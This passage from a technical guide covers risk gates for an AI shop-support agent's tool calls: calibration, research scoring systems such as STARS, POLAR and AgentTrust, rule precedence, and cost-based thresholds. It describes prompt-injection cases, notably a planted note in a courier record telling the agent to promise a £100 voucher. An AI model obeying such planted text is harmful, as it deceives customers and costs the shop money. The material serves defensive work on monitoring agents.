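Suppose the shop scores 1,000 refunds, lets them all run, and finds out afterwards which were fraudulent or mistaken. The scores are calibrated if they match the observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the refunds scored 0.10 should turn out to be fraudulent or mistaken.

| Score | Refunds | Average score | Bad refunds | Observed rate | Gap | Share of refunds × gap |
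|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 700 | 0.04 | 14 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 200 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 80 | 0.45 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 20 | 0.80 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.006 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the sum of the last column. In symbols, with *n* refunds in band *b* out of *N* in total,

$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{average score}_b - \text{observed rate}_b\big|$$

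The ECE here is 0.056, so the score is off by 5.6 percentage points on average. The error is largest where the shop most needs an accurate score. For refunds scored 0.80, the observed rate is about 50%, but this band hardly affects the ECE because it holds only 20 refunds. With so few refunds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The ECE also depends on the choice of bands, so a published ECE should include them.

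A low ECE doesn't make a score useful either. If the shop gave every refund a score of 0.064, the overall rate of bad refunds, the ECE would be zero, but the score couldn't distinguish one refund from another. Ranking is a separate property from calibration. The score in the table ranks well, since the observed rate rises from band to band, even though it overstates the risk in every band.

A score that ranks well but has the wrong values is fairly easy to repair, and there are three common methods:

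- **Binning** replaces each score with the observed rate in its band, so 0.45 becomes 0.25. It needs plenty of outcomes in every band, and it erases differences within a band.
- **Isotonic regression** also uses observed rates but lets the data choose the bands. It starts with narrow ones and merges neighbours whenever a higher score has a lower rate, until the rates never fall as the score rises.
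- **Platt scaling** fits an S-shaped curve, $p = 1/(1+e^{-(as+b)})$, where *s* is the old score and *p* the corrected one. It has only two numbers to estimate, *a* and *b*, so it can work with fewer outcomes, but it fits badly if the true relation has another shape.

Each method works on points as well as on probabilities. If 6 of 200 refunds with 50 points turned out bad, then 50 points means about a 3% chance of a bad refund at this shop. The shop should fit the correction on one batch of refunds and measure the ECE on another, because a correction usually looks better on the data it was fitted to than on new data.

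None of these repairs can improve a poor ranking. If a fraudulent refund scores below an honest one, a correction that only stretches or squeezes the scale will keep it below or, at best, make the two scores equal. The shop also needs to know how past refunds turned out to make these repairs, and it can't observe that for refunds the gate blocked.

### Scoring the call in its context

A risk score that assigns each tool a fixed number of points treats the tool as about equally dangerous every time the agent uses it. *STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of risk. Capability risk is the harm a tool could do in general, and activation risk is the danger of a particular call, given the user's request and what has happened in the session so far. For example, a tool that runs shell commands is harmless when it lists the user's files, but dangerous when the agent has just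 read a web page containing instructions to find passwords and send them elsewhere.

STARS estimates capability risk before the session starts, from a tool's permissions, risky words in its description and how trustworthy its source is. Permission to run code or use a database has the full weight of 1.00, while permission to send email has a weight of 0.24. This static score can't exceed 0.40.

STARS uses five signals for activation risk, each between 0 and 1. The first two in the table below come mainly from the request and the call itself, and the other three from the session. In the example, a customer asks where her parcel is, and the agent proposes an email to the address on her order, which the shop's rules permit. In one version, the agent has read an ordinary courier record. In the other, the record contains an attacker's note telling the agent to promise a £100 voucher. The signal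 values are invented, and the weights are the STARS defaults, rescaled to add up to 1 within each group.

| Signal | What it measures | Weight in its group | Ordinary record | Planted note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Risky or destructive wording in the request | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| Arguments | Sensitive values or outgoing content in the call | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Provenance | Untrustworthy sources among earlier tool results | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
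| Trajectory | Risk that has built up over the session | 0.47 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Taint | Untrusted text flowing into a risky action | 0.18 | 0 | 1 |

STARS adds up each group separately and combines them:

$$R_{trigger} = \text{clip}\big(\text{request} + \lambda\, g \cdot \text{context},\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

"Clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. The factor λ is 0.25 by default, and *g* is a gate that stays near 0 unless the tool fits the request. An email fits a question about a parcel, so we can take *g* as 1. STARS can also add a term for destructive requests to powerful tools, but this is off by default. The request part is 0.064 in both versions. The context part is 0.035 for the ordinary record and 0.68 for the planted note, which makes the trigger scores 0.073 and 0.234.

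The last step joins the trigger score to the static one. Because the two have different ranges, STARS first rescales each so that its 5th percentile on a validation set becomes 0 and its 95th becomes 1. It then takes a weighted average:

$$R_{fused} = 0.55\,\tilde R_{static} + 0.45\,\tilde R_{trigger}$$

Suppose the email tool has a static score of 0.25, which becomes 0.49 after rescaling. The rescaled trigger scores are 0.23 for the ordinary email and 0.73 for the email with the planted promise, and the fused scores are 0.37 and 0.60. Zhang and colleagues report a similar case, in which text from an outside email steered an outgoing message. The message passed under the static scores alone and under the context score alone, but was sent for review under the fused score.

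### How well STARS ranks attacks

To test the scores, the group built SIA-Bench, a set of 3,000 proposed tool calls, each with its request, tool description and session context. They used templates and a language model to generate variants of seed cases. They kept all variants of a seed in the same part of the data so that a scorer can't do well by recognising near-copies. One test set of 450 calls has the same mix of attacks as the training data. A second set of 450 contains only prompt injection cases, which the training data doesn't include.

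Each call has a label, ALLOW, ESCALATE or BLOCK, which counts as 0, 0.5 or 1. The target score is 65% this value and 35% a hand-made formula based on the attack type, the context, the tool's permissions and the strength of the evidence. STARS also reads permissions and context, so part of any agreement between its score and the target may come from these shared inputs. Zhang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with the labels alone, and the fused score still ranked calls better than the context score, which partly addresses this concern. But the labels are still judgements about what a gate should do, and nobody ran the calls to measure the harm they caused.

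The table gives ranking and ECE for each test set. Ranking is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when calls with targets of 0.7 or more come near the top of the list. If every call had the same score, the area would equal the share of such calls in the set. ECE here is the gap between score and target.

| Score | Ranking, familiar attacks | ECE, familiar | Ranking, held-out attacks | ECE, held-out |
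|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every call | 0.169 | 0.321 | 0.364 | 0.438 |
| Static score | 0.188 | 0.149 | 0.339 | 0.298 |
| Context score | 0.195 | 0.216 | 0.405 | 0.289 |
| Fused score | 0.204 | 0.277 | 0.439 | 0.298 |

Context adds little on familiar attacks. Of the 45 calls with the highest fused scores, about 9 are high-risk, the same as with the static score and slightly more than the 7 or 8 in a random selection. On prompt injection, the static score does worse than giving every call the same score, because a planted note doesn't change the tool. Of the 45 prompt-injection calls with the highest fused scores, 25 are high-risk, compared with about 16 in a random selection. That improvement helps a reviewer who can check only a tenth of the calls, although the 25 are only 15% of the 164 high-risk calls in the set.

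The calibration results are harder to interpret because the paper's table and appendix disagree. In the table, the fused score is less well calibrated than the context score, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that fusion improves ranking but worsens calibration. In the appendix, the fused score is the better calibrated of the two, with an ECE of 0.081 on familiar attacks and 0.098 on held-out ones, against 0.244 and 0.331 for the context score. The paper doesn't explain the difference or define how it computes the ECE, so it is unclear which method is better calibrated. Both sets of figures show fusion improving ranking on held-out attacks, though the gain is much smaller in the appendix (0.449 against 0.443). A shop that uses STARS should treat its output as points. It would also still have to choose thresholds, which in the group's tests made a large difference to how many harmless calls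 the gate stopped.

### Whether the call can be undone

*POLAR* grades whether software could reverse a call. A person who knows the business writes down, for each tool, how to undo it and with what confidence *w* between 0 and 1. The gate then looks for a sequence of steps that would restore the earlier state, and scores each step:

| How the step can be undone | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | *w* |
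| Another tool reverses it while some condition holds | *w*, or 0 if the condition fails |
| Another tool makes up for it with some loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| It uses something up, or has effects outside the system | 0 |

A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR's strict policy refuses anything below 0.80. In the shop, deleting a duplicate order might score 0.95 as long as last night's backup contains it. If the agent also emails the customer about the deletion, the sequence scores 0, because nobody can recall the email. Higher scores mean safer actions, so a designer has to subtract the score from 1 before adding it to a risk score.

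A test on simulated customer service shows why reversibility shouldn't decide alone. With POLAR as a strict gate, average task reward rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and business domain. Four of six models improved in the airline domain, by 0.11 to 0.18, but five of six did worse in retail. The retail reward for gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213, and POLAR had blocked that model's attempts to process returns 150 times. Returns score 0 because they have effects outside the system, but many customers contact a shop to make one.

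Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test with one model, a version of POLAR that refused nearly every change gained 0.087, while the full version gained 0.080. The reward measures completed tasks, and nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the test can't show how much harm the gate prevented. For the support agent, "hard to undo" is a good reason to add points to a refund's risk score but not to refuse the refund.

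### Attributes from a language model

The five attributes in MetaPermit are a language model's answers to five questions: whether the user wants an action at all, whether the goal is clear, whether the action risks irreversible harm or disclosure of private data, whether the tool serves the goal, and whether the request justifies the values in the call. Only the last answer differs between the transfer to Eve and the transfer to Bob.

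The risk grade matters mainly in combination with whether the user's goal is ambiguous. When the goal is ambiguous, the gate allows a low-risk call but denies a high-risk one and tells the agent to ask the user. For example, if a customer writes "please sort out my order", the support agent could look the order up but would have to ask before refunding it.

Ma and colleagues also tested how easily an attacker can change these answers. They gave the model 95 malicious calls, along with text that revealed the scheme and listed the answers that would get the call through. The risk grade changed to the attacker's preferred value in 16.8% of calls. The answers about whether the tool and its values fit the request never did, and the gate blocked all 95 calls. The risk grade was the easiest of the five answers to manipulate, which is a reason not to let a gate depend on it alone.

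The answers also vary without any attack. The group put 50 requests to the model 20 times each, and all five answers stayed the same across the 20 runs for only 6% of requests. The final verdict was stable for 42%, since different answers can lead to the same verdict under the rules. A model that gave the verdict directly was stable for 32%. MetaPermit was therefore 31% more consistent in relative terms, but its verdict still changed at least once for 58% of requests.

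### Language models as judges of risk

A shop could also ask a language model for the risk score. Tang and colleagues tested how well models recognise danger in 328 risky episodes from simulated agent tasks. When the models read a description of one or two sentences, such as that an agent had deleted files without checking whether they mattered, every model recognised the risk more than 98% of the time. When they read the full record of the same episode, with its tool calls and results, they recognised the risk between 60.3% and 88.4% of the time. Most of the models are from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may do better, although the gap between the two results was only slightly smaller for the stronger models in this group.

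This suggests giving the judge a short summary of the proposed call. Tang and colleagues did so with a second model, which rewrote the session in general terms before the judge saw it. The judge could then reject an action and make the agent try again. With GPT-4o in all the roles, the agent stayed safe in 72.3% of episodes, compared with 9.1% without any protection and 53.6% with only a safety instruction in its prompt. A language model also decided which episodes counted as safe, so any errors it made affect these percentages.

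Neither result measures calibration. All 328 episodes were risky, so a judge that called every episode risky would have scored 100%, and the test can't reveal false alarms. Ma and colleagues measured how stable a model's answers are, but a model can give the same wrong answer 20 times in a row. When a judge returns 0.9 for a refund, neither result gives the shop reason to expect nine in ten such refunds to be bad. The shop can record the number, wait for the outcomes and fit a correction, as it would for points. It would have to repeat this work whenever it changed the judge's model or prompt.

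## Combining rules and score in one policy

The shop now has rules for eight kinds of call and a score for the other three. Its policy must also specify what happens when a rule and the score disagree, such as when a rule permits an order lookup that scores as high-risk. There are at least four ways to handle this, each used in a working system.

In the examples, a score below 0.003 gives ALLOW, a score from 0.003 up to 0.315 gives REQUIRE APPROVAL, and a score of 0.315 or more gives BLOCK. The next section derives these thresholds from the cost of each kind of mistake. The refund rule also changes because the shop has started selling machines that cost more than £500. The gate now holds refunds between £500 and £1,000 for approval and blocks only those above £1,000.

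### Rules first, and the score for what remains

```
export to an outside address      -> BLOCK, stop
lookup of the customer's order    -> ALLOW, stop
refund above £500, up to £1,000   -> REQUIRE APPROVAL, stop
anything else the shop permits    -> decide by score
```

In *OpenAgentFlow*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a staged gate of this type for groups of agents that work in the same session. The gate first applies explicit rules about what the agent may do, which can allow, deny or rewrite a call, or mark it for mandatory review. It then checks whether the call contains private values that appeared earlier in the session, such as a phone number from the contacts list. A small language model assesses calls that are still undecided. A final reviewer decides any that remain unresolved, as well as any marked for review, even if the small model returned ALLOW. These later stages return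 verdicts instead of a number, but a score with two thresholds could do the same job.

The main benefit is that the expensive check runs on fewer calls. In a test on 1,220 recorded agent actions, the final reviewer was a larger language model, Qwen3.8-27B, and only 502 actions reached it. The group also ran the same model on every action. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Arrangement | Unsafe actions missed, of 352 | Safe actions stopped, of 868 |
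|---|---|---|
| Larger model checks everything | 5 | 99 |
| Staged path | 12 | 17 |

In both arrangements, the larger model wrongly stopped about 11% of the safe actions it received. The staged path stopped fewer safe actions because it sent the model only 156 of them, but it also missed seven more unsafe actions. No call in this test went to a person, so the test did not measure the effect of human review.

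Such a policy typically fails when an early rule makes a decision that later stages can't correct. If the shop wrote the rule "email to the address on the order -> ALLOW, stop", the email promising a £100 voucher because of a planted note would go out without being scored. Chen and colleagues also ran 300 constructed cases. The rules and the private-value check alone got 280 right, but they missed ten disguised leaks and blocked ten harmless calls containing values that looked private, such as order numbers. Adding the language-model stages caught one of the ten leaks and removed none of the false blocks.

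### The score as a condition inside a rule

Radar, the fraud tool of the payments company Stripe, gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 100. Stripe's *Supported attributes* lists the score alongside facts such as the amount and the card's country, and a business can use any of them in its rules. By default, a score of 65 counts as elevated risk and 75 as the highest level. A business might write:

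```
Block  if :risk_score: >= 75
Review if :risk_score: >= 65 and :amount_in_gbp: > 200
Review if :risk_score: >= 50 and :is_new_card_on_customer:
```

Each rule can have its own cut-off, so the business can tolerate a score of 60 from a familiar card and review the same score from a new one. A manager can read the rule and see why a payment was sent for review. "Review" in Radar is weaker than REQUIRE APPROVAL, though, because Stripe charges the customer first and then puts the payment in a queue for someone to check. That works for a payment because the business can refund it, but it wouldn't work for an email, which the business can't take back once it's sent.

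This design can fail unnoticed when the score is missing. According to Stripe's *Rules reference*, any comparison with a missing attribute is false, so a rule that blocks scores of 75 or more doesn't match an unscored payment. Rewriting it as "block if NOT (score below 75)" doesn't help, because Radar also treats the negated comparison as false. The rule's author has to test for a missing score with the `is_missing` function. A rule that allows low scores is safer in this respect, because it doesn't match unscored payments either.

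Putting score cut-offs in individual rules also makes the policy harder to maintain. If thirty rules contain a cut-off and a new version of the scoring model gives generally higher scores, somebody has to revisit all thirty.

### Rules that choose the thresholds

```
issue_refund     -> low = 0.003, high = 0.315
delete_records   -> low = 0.020, high = 0.500
```

Here a rule sets the thresholds, and the score then determines the verdict. The figures for deletions are invented, on the assumption that the shop can restore a duplicate order from a backup and so can accept more risk.

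Yang, Lihinikaduarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent*, use this design for a program that checks text before it leaves a web browser. Their score starts from *L*, the likelihood that sending the text would conflict with the website's privacy policy:

$$R = \min(1,\; L \cdot S \cdot T)$$

*S* represents how sensitive the data is, adjusted for who receives it, for what purpose, and whether the user started the action. It can't exceed 1. *T* runs from 0.8 for a clear privacy policy to 1.3 when there is no policy evidence. The most sensitive kind of data in the text selects the thresholds:

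| Sensitivity | Examples | Sent unchanged below | Blocked from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Passwords, health and financial data | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| High | Phone number, precise location | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Moderate | Email address, search history | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Low | Cookies, language | 0.45 | 0.80 |

When the score falls between the two thresholds, GuardianAgent rewrites the text to remove personal details instead of asking a person. At a score of 0.30, for example, it would rewrite a message containing a phone number but send one containing only an email address.

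The group scored the same 200 texts in four situations, with *L* fixed at 0.7. When the website itself received the texts for its basic function, the average score was 0.119 and all 200 passed unchanged. When a service provider received them for analytics, the average was 0.413 and GuardianAgent rewrote 98%. When an advertising network received them for profiling, the average was 0.909 and GuardianAgent blocked 99.5%. Context can therefore change the verdict on identical text. Only the score varied between situations, so the results aren't evidence that four pairs of thresholds work better than one.

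The design depends on putting each call in the right category. A message that contains a password and scores 0.40 should be rewritten, but if the program mistakes the password for a cookie, the message goes out unchanged. Sensitivity also both raises the score and lowers the thresholds, so anyone who adjusts one of these effects has to check the other.

GuardianAgent has no absolute prohibitions either. Since *S* is at most 1 and *T* at most 1.3, any likelihood below about 0.077 gives a score under 0.10, and the text passes even if it contains a password. The shop could fix this in its own gate by setting both thresholds to zero for a forbidden kind of call, which creates a hard rule because every possible score then leads to BLOCK.

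### Two verdicts, and the stricter one stands

```
rule_verdict   = strictest verdict among the matching rules
score_verdict  = verdict from the thresholds
final verdict  = stricter of the two
```

*AgentTrust*, which already takes the maximum across its own rules, also tests taking the maximum of the rules' verdict and one from a language model, DeepSeek-V3. If the rules return BLOCK, that verdict is final. Otherwise, the system queries the model and keeps the more severe of the two verdicts. The model returns a verdict rather than a continuous score, but the combination step would be the same for a score.

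The test used two sets of labelled actions. Besides ALLOW, BLOCK and REVIEW, the system has a WARN verdict, which lets the action run with a warning. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Test set | Version | Dangerous actions that ran | Safe actions flagged | Exact verdict correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 actions | Rules only | 7 of 129 | 3 of 133 | 95.0% |
| 300 actions | Stricter of rules and model | 1 of 129 | 12 of 133 | 88.0% |
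| 630 actions | Rules only | 22 of 344 | 4 of 188 | 95.4% |
| 630 actions | Stricter of rules and model | 1 of 344 | 9 of 188 | 90.5% |

The combination nearly eliminated misses, but it also raised more false alarms. Some of those alarms are only warnings, so the combination may have stopped fewer safe actions than it flagged. The rules also had an advantage on the larger set because the developer had added rules for cases there that the original rules missed.

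On the larger set, the combined version got about 31 fewer verdicts exactly right, though it flagged only five more safe actions. The model must therefore have given a stricter verdict to at least 26 of the 98 actions labelled WARN, which are moderately risky operations that should have run. *AgentTrust* attributes the drop to safe actions outnumbering dangerous ones, but that can't be right for this set, which has 188 safe and 344 dangerous actions.

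When the more cautious component wins every disagreement, the usual problem is that false alarms accumulate. If the rules wrongly stop 2% of harmless calls and the score wrongly stops 3%, together they stop 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 4.9%, assuming their mistakes are independent. The combination also misses fewer harmful calls. If each component independently misses 10% of them, both miss only 1%. In practice their mistakes often overlap, which makes both effects smaller.

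A pilot on the smaller set queried the model only when the rules returned WARN or REVIEW. It kept about 80% of the reduction in misses, with about 30% of the added false alarms. This approach resembles the system's normal pipeline, but it means the model never checks a call the rules have allowed. It would also reduce waiting, because querying the model after every verdict except BLOCK raised the median time per decision on that set from 1.7 milliseconds to about 1.5 seconds.

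### When an allow rule meets a high score

Precedence decides which verdict stands when several apply. Radar sets it by the type of action a rule takes. It first checks rules that request extra authentication from the card's bank, and a match there doesn't end the evaluation. It then checks allow rules, block rules and review rules, in that order, and stops at the first match. The order of rules within a type doesn't affect the outcome.

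In an example from Stripe, a business allows US payments at normal risk and blocks payments above $1,000. A $1,500 US payment at normal risk meets both conditions and goes through, because Radar never reaches the block rule. If the business also allows every payment under $10, an $8 payment goes through at any risk score. If the strictest verdict applied instead, Radar would block the $1,500 payment, and a high score could stop the $8 one.

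Allow-first precedence lets a business make exceptions, such as for a wholesale customer whose large orders keep triggering false alarms, without editing its other rules. But each allow rule overrides every block rule, including ones added later by someone who has forgotten the exception. An engineer who adds "allow calls from the night-shift agent" to the shop's policy may not realize that this also permits exports to outside addresses.

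With strictest-wins precedence, adding a rule can make the gate stricter but never looser, so a colleague can approve a new rule without checking whether it disables an old one. Exceptions are awkward, though, because whoever writes the policy has to put them in the blocking rule, as in "block refunds above £1,000 unless the customer is on the wholesale list". If the score's verdict is combined with the rules' verdicts in the same way, a trusted customer with a high risk score stays blocked until the policy exempts that case.

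A policy can combine the two schemes by checking hard rules first and then letting selected allow rules end the evaluation. The shop gets its exceptions, but none of them can override a prohibition.

### A score that may tighten but never loosen a hard rule

The score should be able to make a verdict stricter, but no score should be able to weaken a hard rule. To state this exactly, rank the verdicts ALLOW < REQUIRE APPROVAL < BLOCK, and let *g*(*c*, *s*) be the final verdict on call *c* with score *s*. If a hard rule matches *c*, then

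$$g(c, s) = \text{BLOCK} \quad \text{for every } s,$$

including when *s* is missing. A stronger version protects approval rules too. If *r*(*c*) is the strictest verdict among the matching rules, it requires *g*(*c*, *s*) ≥ *r*(*c*) for every *s*. The strictest-wins design satisfies this automatically. Its final verdict is the maximum of *r*(*c*) and the verdict from the score, and a maximum is never lower than either of its parts.

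| Design | Can a low score undo a hard BLOCK? | Can a high score stop a call that a rule allows? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules first (OpenAgentFlow) | No, a denial by rule is final | Not after a final ALLOW |
| Score inside rules (Stripe Radar) | Yes, through an allow rule | Not after an allow rule matches |
| Rules choose thresholds (GuardianAgent) | It has no hard BLOCK to protect | It has no allow rules, so the score always decides |
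| Stricter verdict stands (AgentTrust, as tested with the model) | No | Yes |

Radar's violation is easy to overlook because each rule looks reasonable on its own. In the $1,500 example, the payment bypasses the $1,000 limit because its risk is normal. A business can avoid this by writing no allow rules, but Radar doesn't require this.

OpenAgentFlow prevents denials from being overturned, but its final reviewer can allow an action marked for review. In the tests, that reviewer was a language model. If the shop adopted this design, a model could approve a refund that the policy reserved for a person. Ensuring that a person decides these cases requires a human as the final reviewer.

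The property doesn't protect the inputs to a rule, so a hard rule can still miss an outside address that the agent has labelled internal.

### An algorithm for the shop

The shop can combine parts of all four designs. Its hard rules run first, the matching rule sets the thresholds, and the stricter verdict applies. Some allow rules are marked "final", which ends the evaluation before the gate requests a score. "Scored" rules cover the kinds of call the shop permits depending on the score.

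```
# strictness: ALLOW < REQUIRE APPROVAL < BLOCK

decide(call):
    matched = all rules whose conditions the call meets
        # If a needed value is missing, hard and approval
        # rules count as met. Allow and scored rules do not.

    if matched is empty or contains a hard rule:
        return log(call, matched, BLOCK)

    if matched contains an approval rule:
        rule_verdict = REQUIRE APPROVAL
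    else:
        rule_verdict = ALLOW

    if rule_verdict = ALLOW and matched contains a final allow rule:
        return log(call, matched, ALLOW)

    low, high = thresholds for this kind of call
    score = request_score(call, time limit = 300 ms)

    if score is missing, late, an error, or not a number from 0 to 1:
        score_verdict = REQUIRE APPROVAL
    else if score < low:
        score_verdict = ALLOW
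    else if score < high:
        score_verdict = REQUIRE APPROVAL
    else:
        score_verdict = BLOCK

    verdict = stricter of rule_verdict and score_verdict
    return log(call, matched, verdict, score, low, high)
```

For rules that restrict a call, the gate treats missing values in the opposite way to Radar's default. If a refund request has no amount, the gate can't check whether the refund exceeds £1,000, so it treats the hard rule as met and blocks the refund. The gate also returns BLOCK for a call that matches no rule, because nobody at the shop has permitted that kind of call.

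### When the score is missing, late or broken

If the score fails, the call goes to a person for approval rather than to BLOCK, because the shop has already decided that the agent may make this kind of call. The gate lacks evidence about the particular refund, and a person can look for it in the account and the courier record. Similarly, *AgentTrust* returns REVIEW if the language model it uses as a judge is unreachable, takes too long or sends an answer that the program can't parse. Automated tests check part of this behaviour.

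It also returns REVIEW if the policy engine crashes. The shop's enforcement point should instead block a call when `decide` returns no verdict. If the crash happens before the gate has tested the hard rules, a reviewer might approve an export that a hard rule forbids, without knowing that the rule never ran.

The range check catches NaN ("not a number"), a special value that a failed calculation can produce. In most programming languages, every comparison of size with NaN is false, so without the check, NaN would fall through to BLOCK in the code above. If the code instead tested for high scores first and left ALLOW as the last case, an unchecked NaN would fall through to ALLOW. The check also catches many scores from a service that has switched from probabilities to a scale of 0 to 100.

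A score may arrive after the time limit, when the refund is already waiting for approval. The gate can add the score to the reviewer's information and change the verdict to BLOCK if the score is at or above the upper threshold. It shouldn't release the refund because of a late low score, since a reviewer may already be examining the case.

If scoring failures go to reviewers, every refund waits for a person whenever the scoring service is down, even if that lasts an hour. Unless the allow rule for order lookups is final, those wait too, and the agent can do almost nothing. An attacker who can slow the scoring service, perhaps by sending very long messages, could fill the review queue.

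### What to record

OpenAgentFlow stores a summary of each action with the rule or stage that decided it, the outcome and the evidence. *AgentTrust* makes the triggered rules and detected risk factors compulsory fields in its report, so the program can't leave them out. A gate with a numeric score also needs the number, the version of the scoring model and the thresholds in force at the time, because all of these may have changed by the time someone investigates a bad refund. An entry for one held refund might look like this:

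```
call             issue_refund, order 5518, £40, original card
policy version   14
rules matched    refund up to £500 (scored)
rule verdict     ALLOW
score            0.08, model version 6
thresholds       0.003 and 0.315
score verdict    REQUIRE APPROVAL
final verdict    REQUIRE APPROVAL
```

Logging the two intermediate verdicts separately lets the shop count how often the score changed the outcome and work out how the same calls would have turned out under other thresholds, without rerunning the agent. When no score arrives, the log entry should give the reason, such as a timeout, and leave the score blank, because a zero would look like a very safe call in later analysis.

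The gate should write the entry before it releases the call. If it releases the call first and crashes before writing the entry, the money has left and nobody can see why.

### Seven calls through the gate

All seven calls use the thresholds 0.003 and 0.315. The allow rule for order lookups has no "final" mark at first.

| | Proposed call | Matching rule | Score | Rule verdict | Score verdict | Final verdict |
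|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £40 refund | Scored | 0.001 | ALLOW | ALLOW | ALLOW |
| 2 | £40 refund | Scored | 0.08 | ALLOW | REQUIRE APPROVAL | REQUIRE APPROVAL |
| 3 | £40 refund | Scored | 0.5 | ALLOW | BLOCK | BLOCK |
| 4 | £900 refund | Approval | 0.001 | REQUIRE APPROVAL | ALLOW | REQUIRE APPROVAL |
| 5 | Customer data to an outside address | Hard | 0.002 | BLOCK | Not needed | BLOCK |
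| 6 | Lookup of the customer's own order | Allow | 0.5 | ALLOW | BLOCK | BLOCK |
| 7 | £40 refund | Scored | None | ALLOW | REQUIRE APPROVAL | REQUIRE APPROVAL |

In the first three calls, the rules permit the refund and the score alone accounts for the different outcomes.

The £900 refund has the same low score as the first £40 refund, but a person still has to approve it because the score can't cancel the approval rule. This will sometimes annoy a reviewer who approves one obviously good refund after another. If that happens often, a manager can openly decide to raise the shop's £500 limit.

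The export's score of 0.002 is below the lower threshold, so a gate that used only the score would allow it. A gate that only chose thresholds by category would also send the file, unless it had a special setting for forbidden calls. A Radar-style policy with a rule allowing every score below 0.003 would send it too. The shop's gate blocks the export under a hard rule without requesting a score, and the table includes the 0.002 only to show what that rule prevents.

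The refund without a score goes to a reviewer. A policy with only the rule "block if the score is at least 0.315" and a default of ALLOW would have allowed it.

The two precedence schemes disagree only on the order lookup. Under strictest-wins, the score of 0.5 blocks it. If the allow rule is final, as in Radar, the lookup runs and the gate never requests the score. The shop should probably make this rule final, because showing a customer's order to the agent handling that customer's question does negligible harm, and the thresholds were chosen with refunds in mind. The high score may reflect a real problem, such as a planted instruction in an earlier courier record, but the gate will still score any later refund or email, where the instruction could do damage. An allow rule for emails shouldn't be final, because an email to the right address can still contain a promise the shop never meant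 to make.

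## Setting the two thresholds

The thresholds 0.003 and 0.315 come from five estimates about the shop's refunds. A miss costs *M* and a false block costs *B*. Holding a refund for human review costs *c*, which covers the reviewer's time and the customer's wait. The reviewer catches a share *d* of the harmful refunds and wrongly rejects a share *f* of the harmless ones.

The shop sets *M* at £1,000, *B* at £50, *c* at £2 and *f* at 0.02, and at first assumes that *d* is 0.9. The £1,000 is more than any refund the shop uses the score to decide, because someone who gets away with one false claim will probably make others before anybody notices. The £50 allows for the complaint and for customers who don't come back.

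### The average cost of each verdict

Let *p* be the probability that a proposed refund is harmful. If the score is calibrated, *p* is simply the score. The average costs are:

| Verdict | Average cost |
|---|---|
| ALLOW | *pM* |
| BLOCK | (1 − *p*)*B* |
| REQUIRE APPROVAL | *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*M* + (1 − *p*)*fB* |

The last row has three parts because the shop pays for every review, loses *M* when the reviewer approves a harmful refund, and loses *B* when the reviewer rejects a harmless one. Approval is cheaper than ALLOW when

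$$c + p(1-d)M + (1-p)fB < pM, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{c+fB}{dM+fB}$$

and cheaper than BLOCK when

$$c + p(1-d)M + (1-p)fB < (1-p)B, \quad\text{which means}\quad p < \frac{(1-f)B-c}{(1-d)M+(1-f)B}$$

With the shop's figures, the lower threshold is 3/901, or about 0.003, and the upper one is 47/149, or about 0.315. The three £40 refunds that the gate handled earlier have these average costs:

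| Score | ALLOW | REQUIRE APPROVAL | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | **£1.00** | £3.10 | £49.95 |
| 0.08 | £80.00 | **£10.92** | £46.00 |
| 0.5 | £500.00 | £52.50 | **£25.00** |

Averages are a fair guide for losses that the shop can absorb many times over, but a poor one for a leak of the whole customer database. This is one reason hard rules handle calls that could cause such a leak.

### Chow's reject option and Yao's three-way decisions

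Chow derived the first version of this rule in 1970 for programs that sort inputs into classes and may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates it for two classes. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs *c*, the program should decline whenever the probability lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. The shop's two formulas give the same result when *M* and *B* are both 1 and the reviewer never makes a mistake (*d* = 1 and *f* = 0).

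Yao's work on three-way decisions treats the delay as a decision with its own losses. The University of Regina's *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* includes his 2010 article on the subject. *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets* (Liu, Yao and Li, 2011) gives the general formula, which calculates the two thresholds from six losses, one for each of the three decisions when the condition holds and one for each when it doesn't. Using the shop's costs as the losses gives exactly the two fractions above.

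Their example is oil exploration, where a company can invest, study the field further or walk away. They assign invented costs and revenues to eight types of oilfield and compute a pair of thresholds for each. If every field has a 35% chance of containing oil, the company should invest in two of the types, study three and walk away from three.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of declining depends on the case. The cost of a hold also varies, which is a reason to vary a gate's thresholds. If a customer is waiting on the phone and a hold costs the shop £10 instead of £2, the approval band for that refund shrinks to 0.012–0.262.

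### How good the reviewer has to be

The 0.9 catch rate was an assumption, and the band depends heavily on it:

| Share of harmful refunds the reviewer catches (*d*) | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.315 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.086 |
| 0.136 | 0.022 | 0.051 |
| 0.062 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

The 0.136 comes from a study described in the next section. With a reviewer like that, the refund scored 0.08 should no longer go to a person, because review would cost £72.04 on average, mostly from harmful refunds that the reviewer approves, while BLOCK would cost £46.

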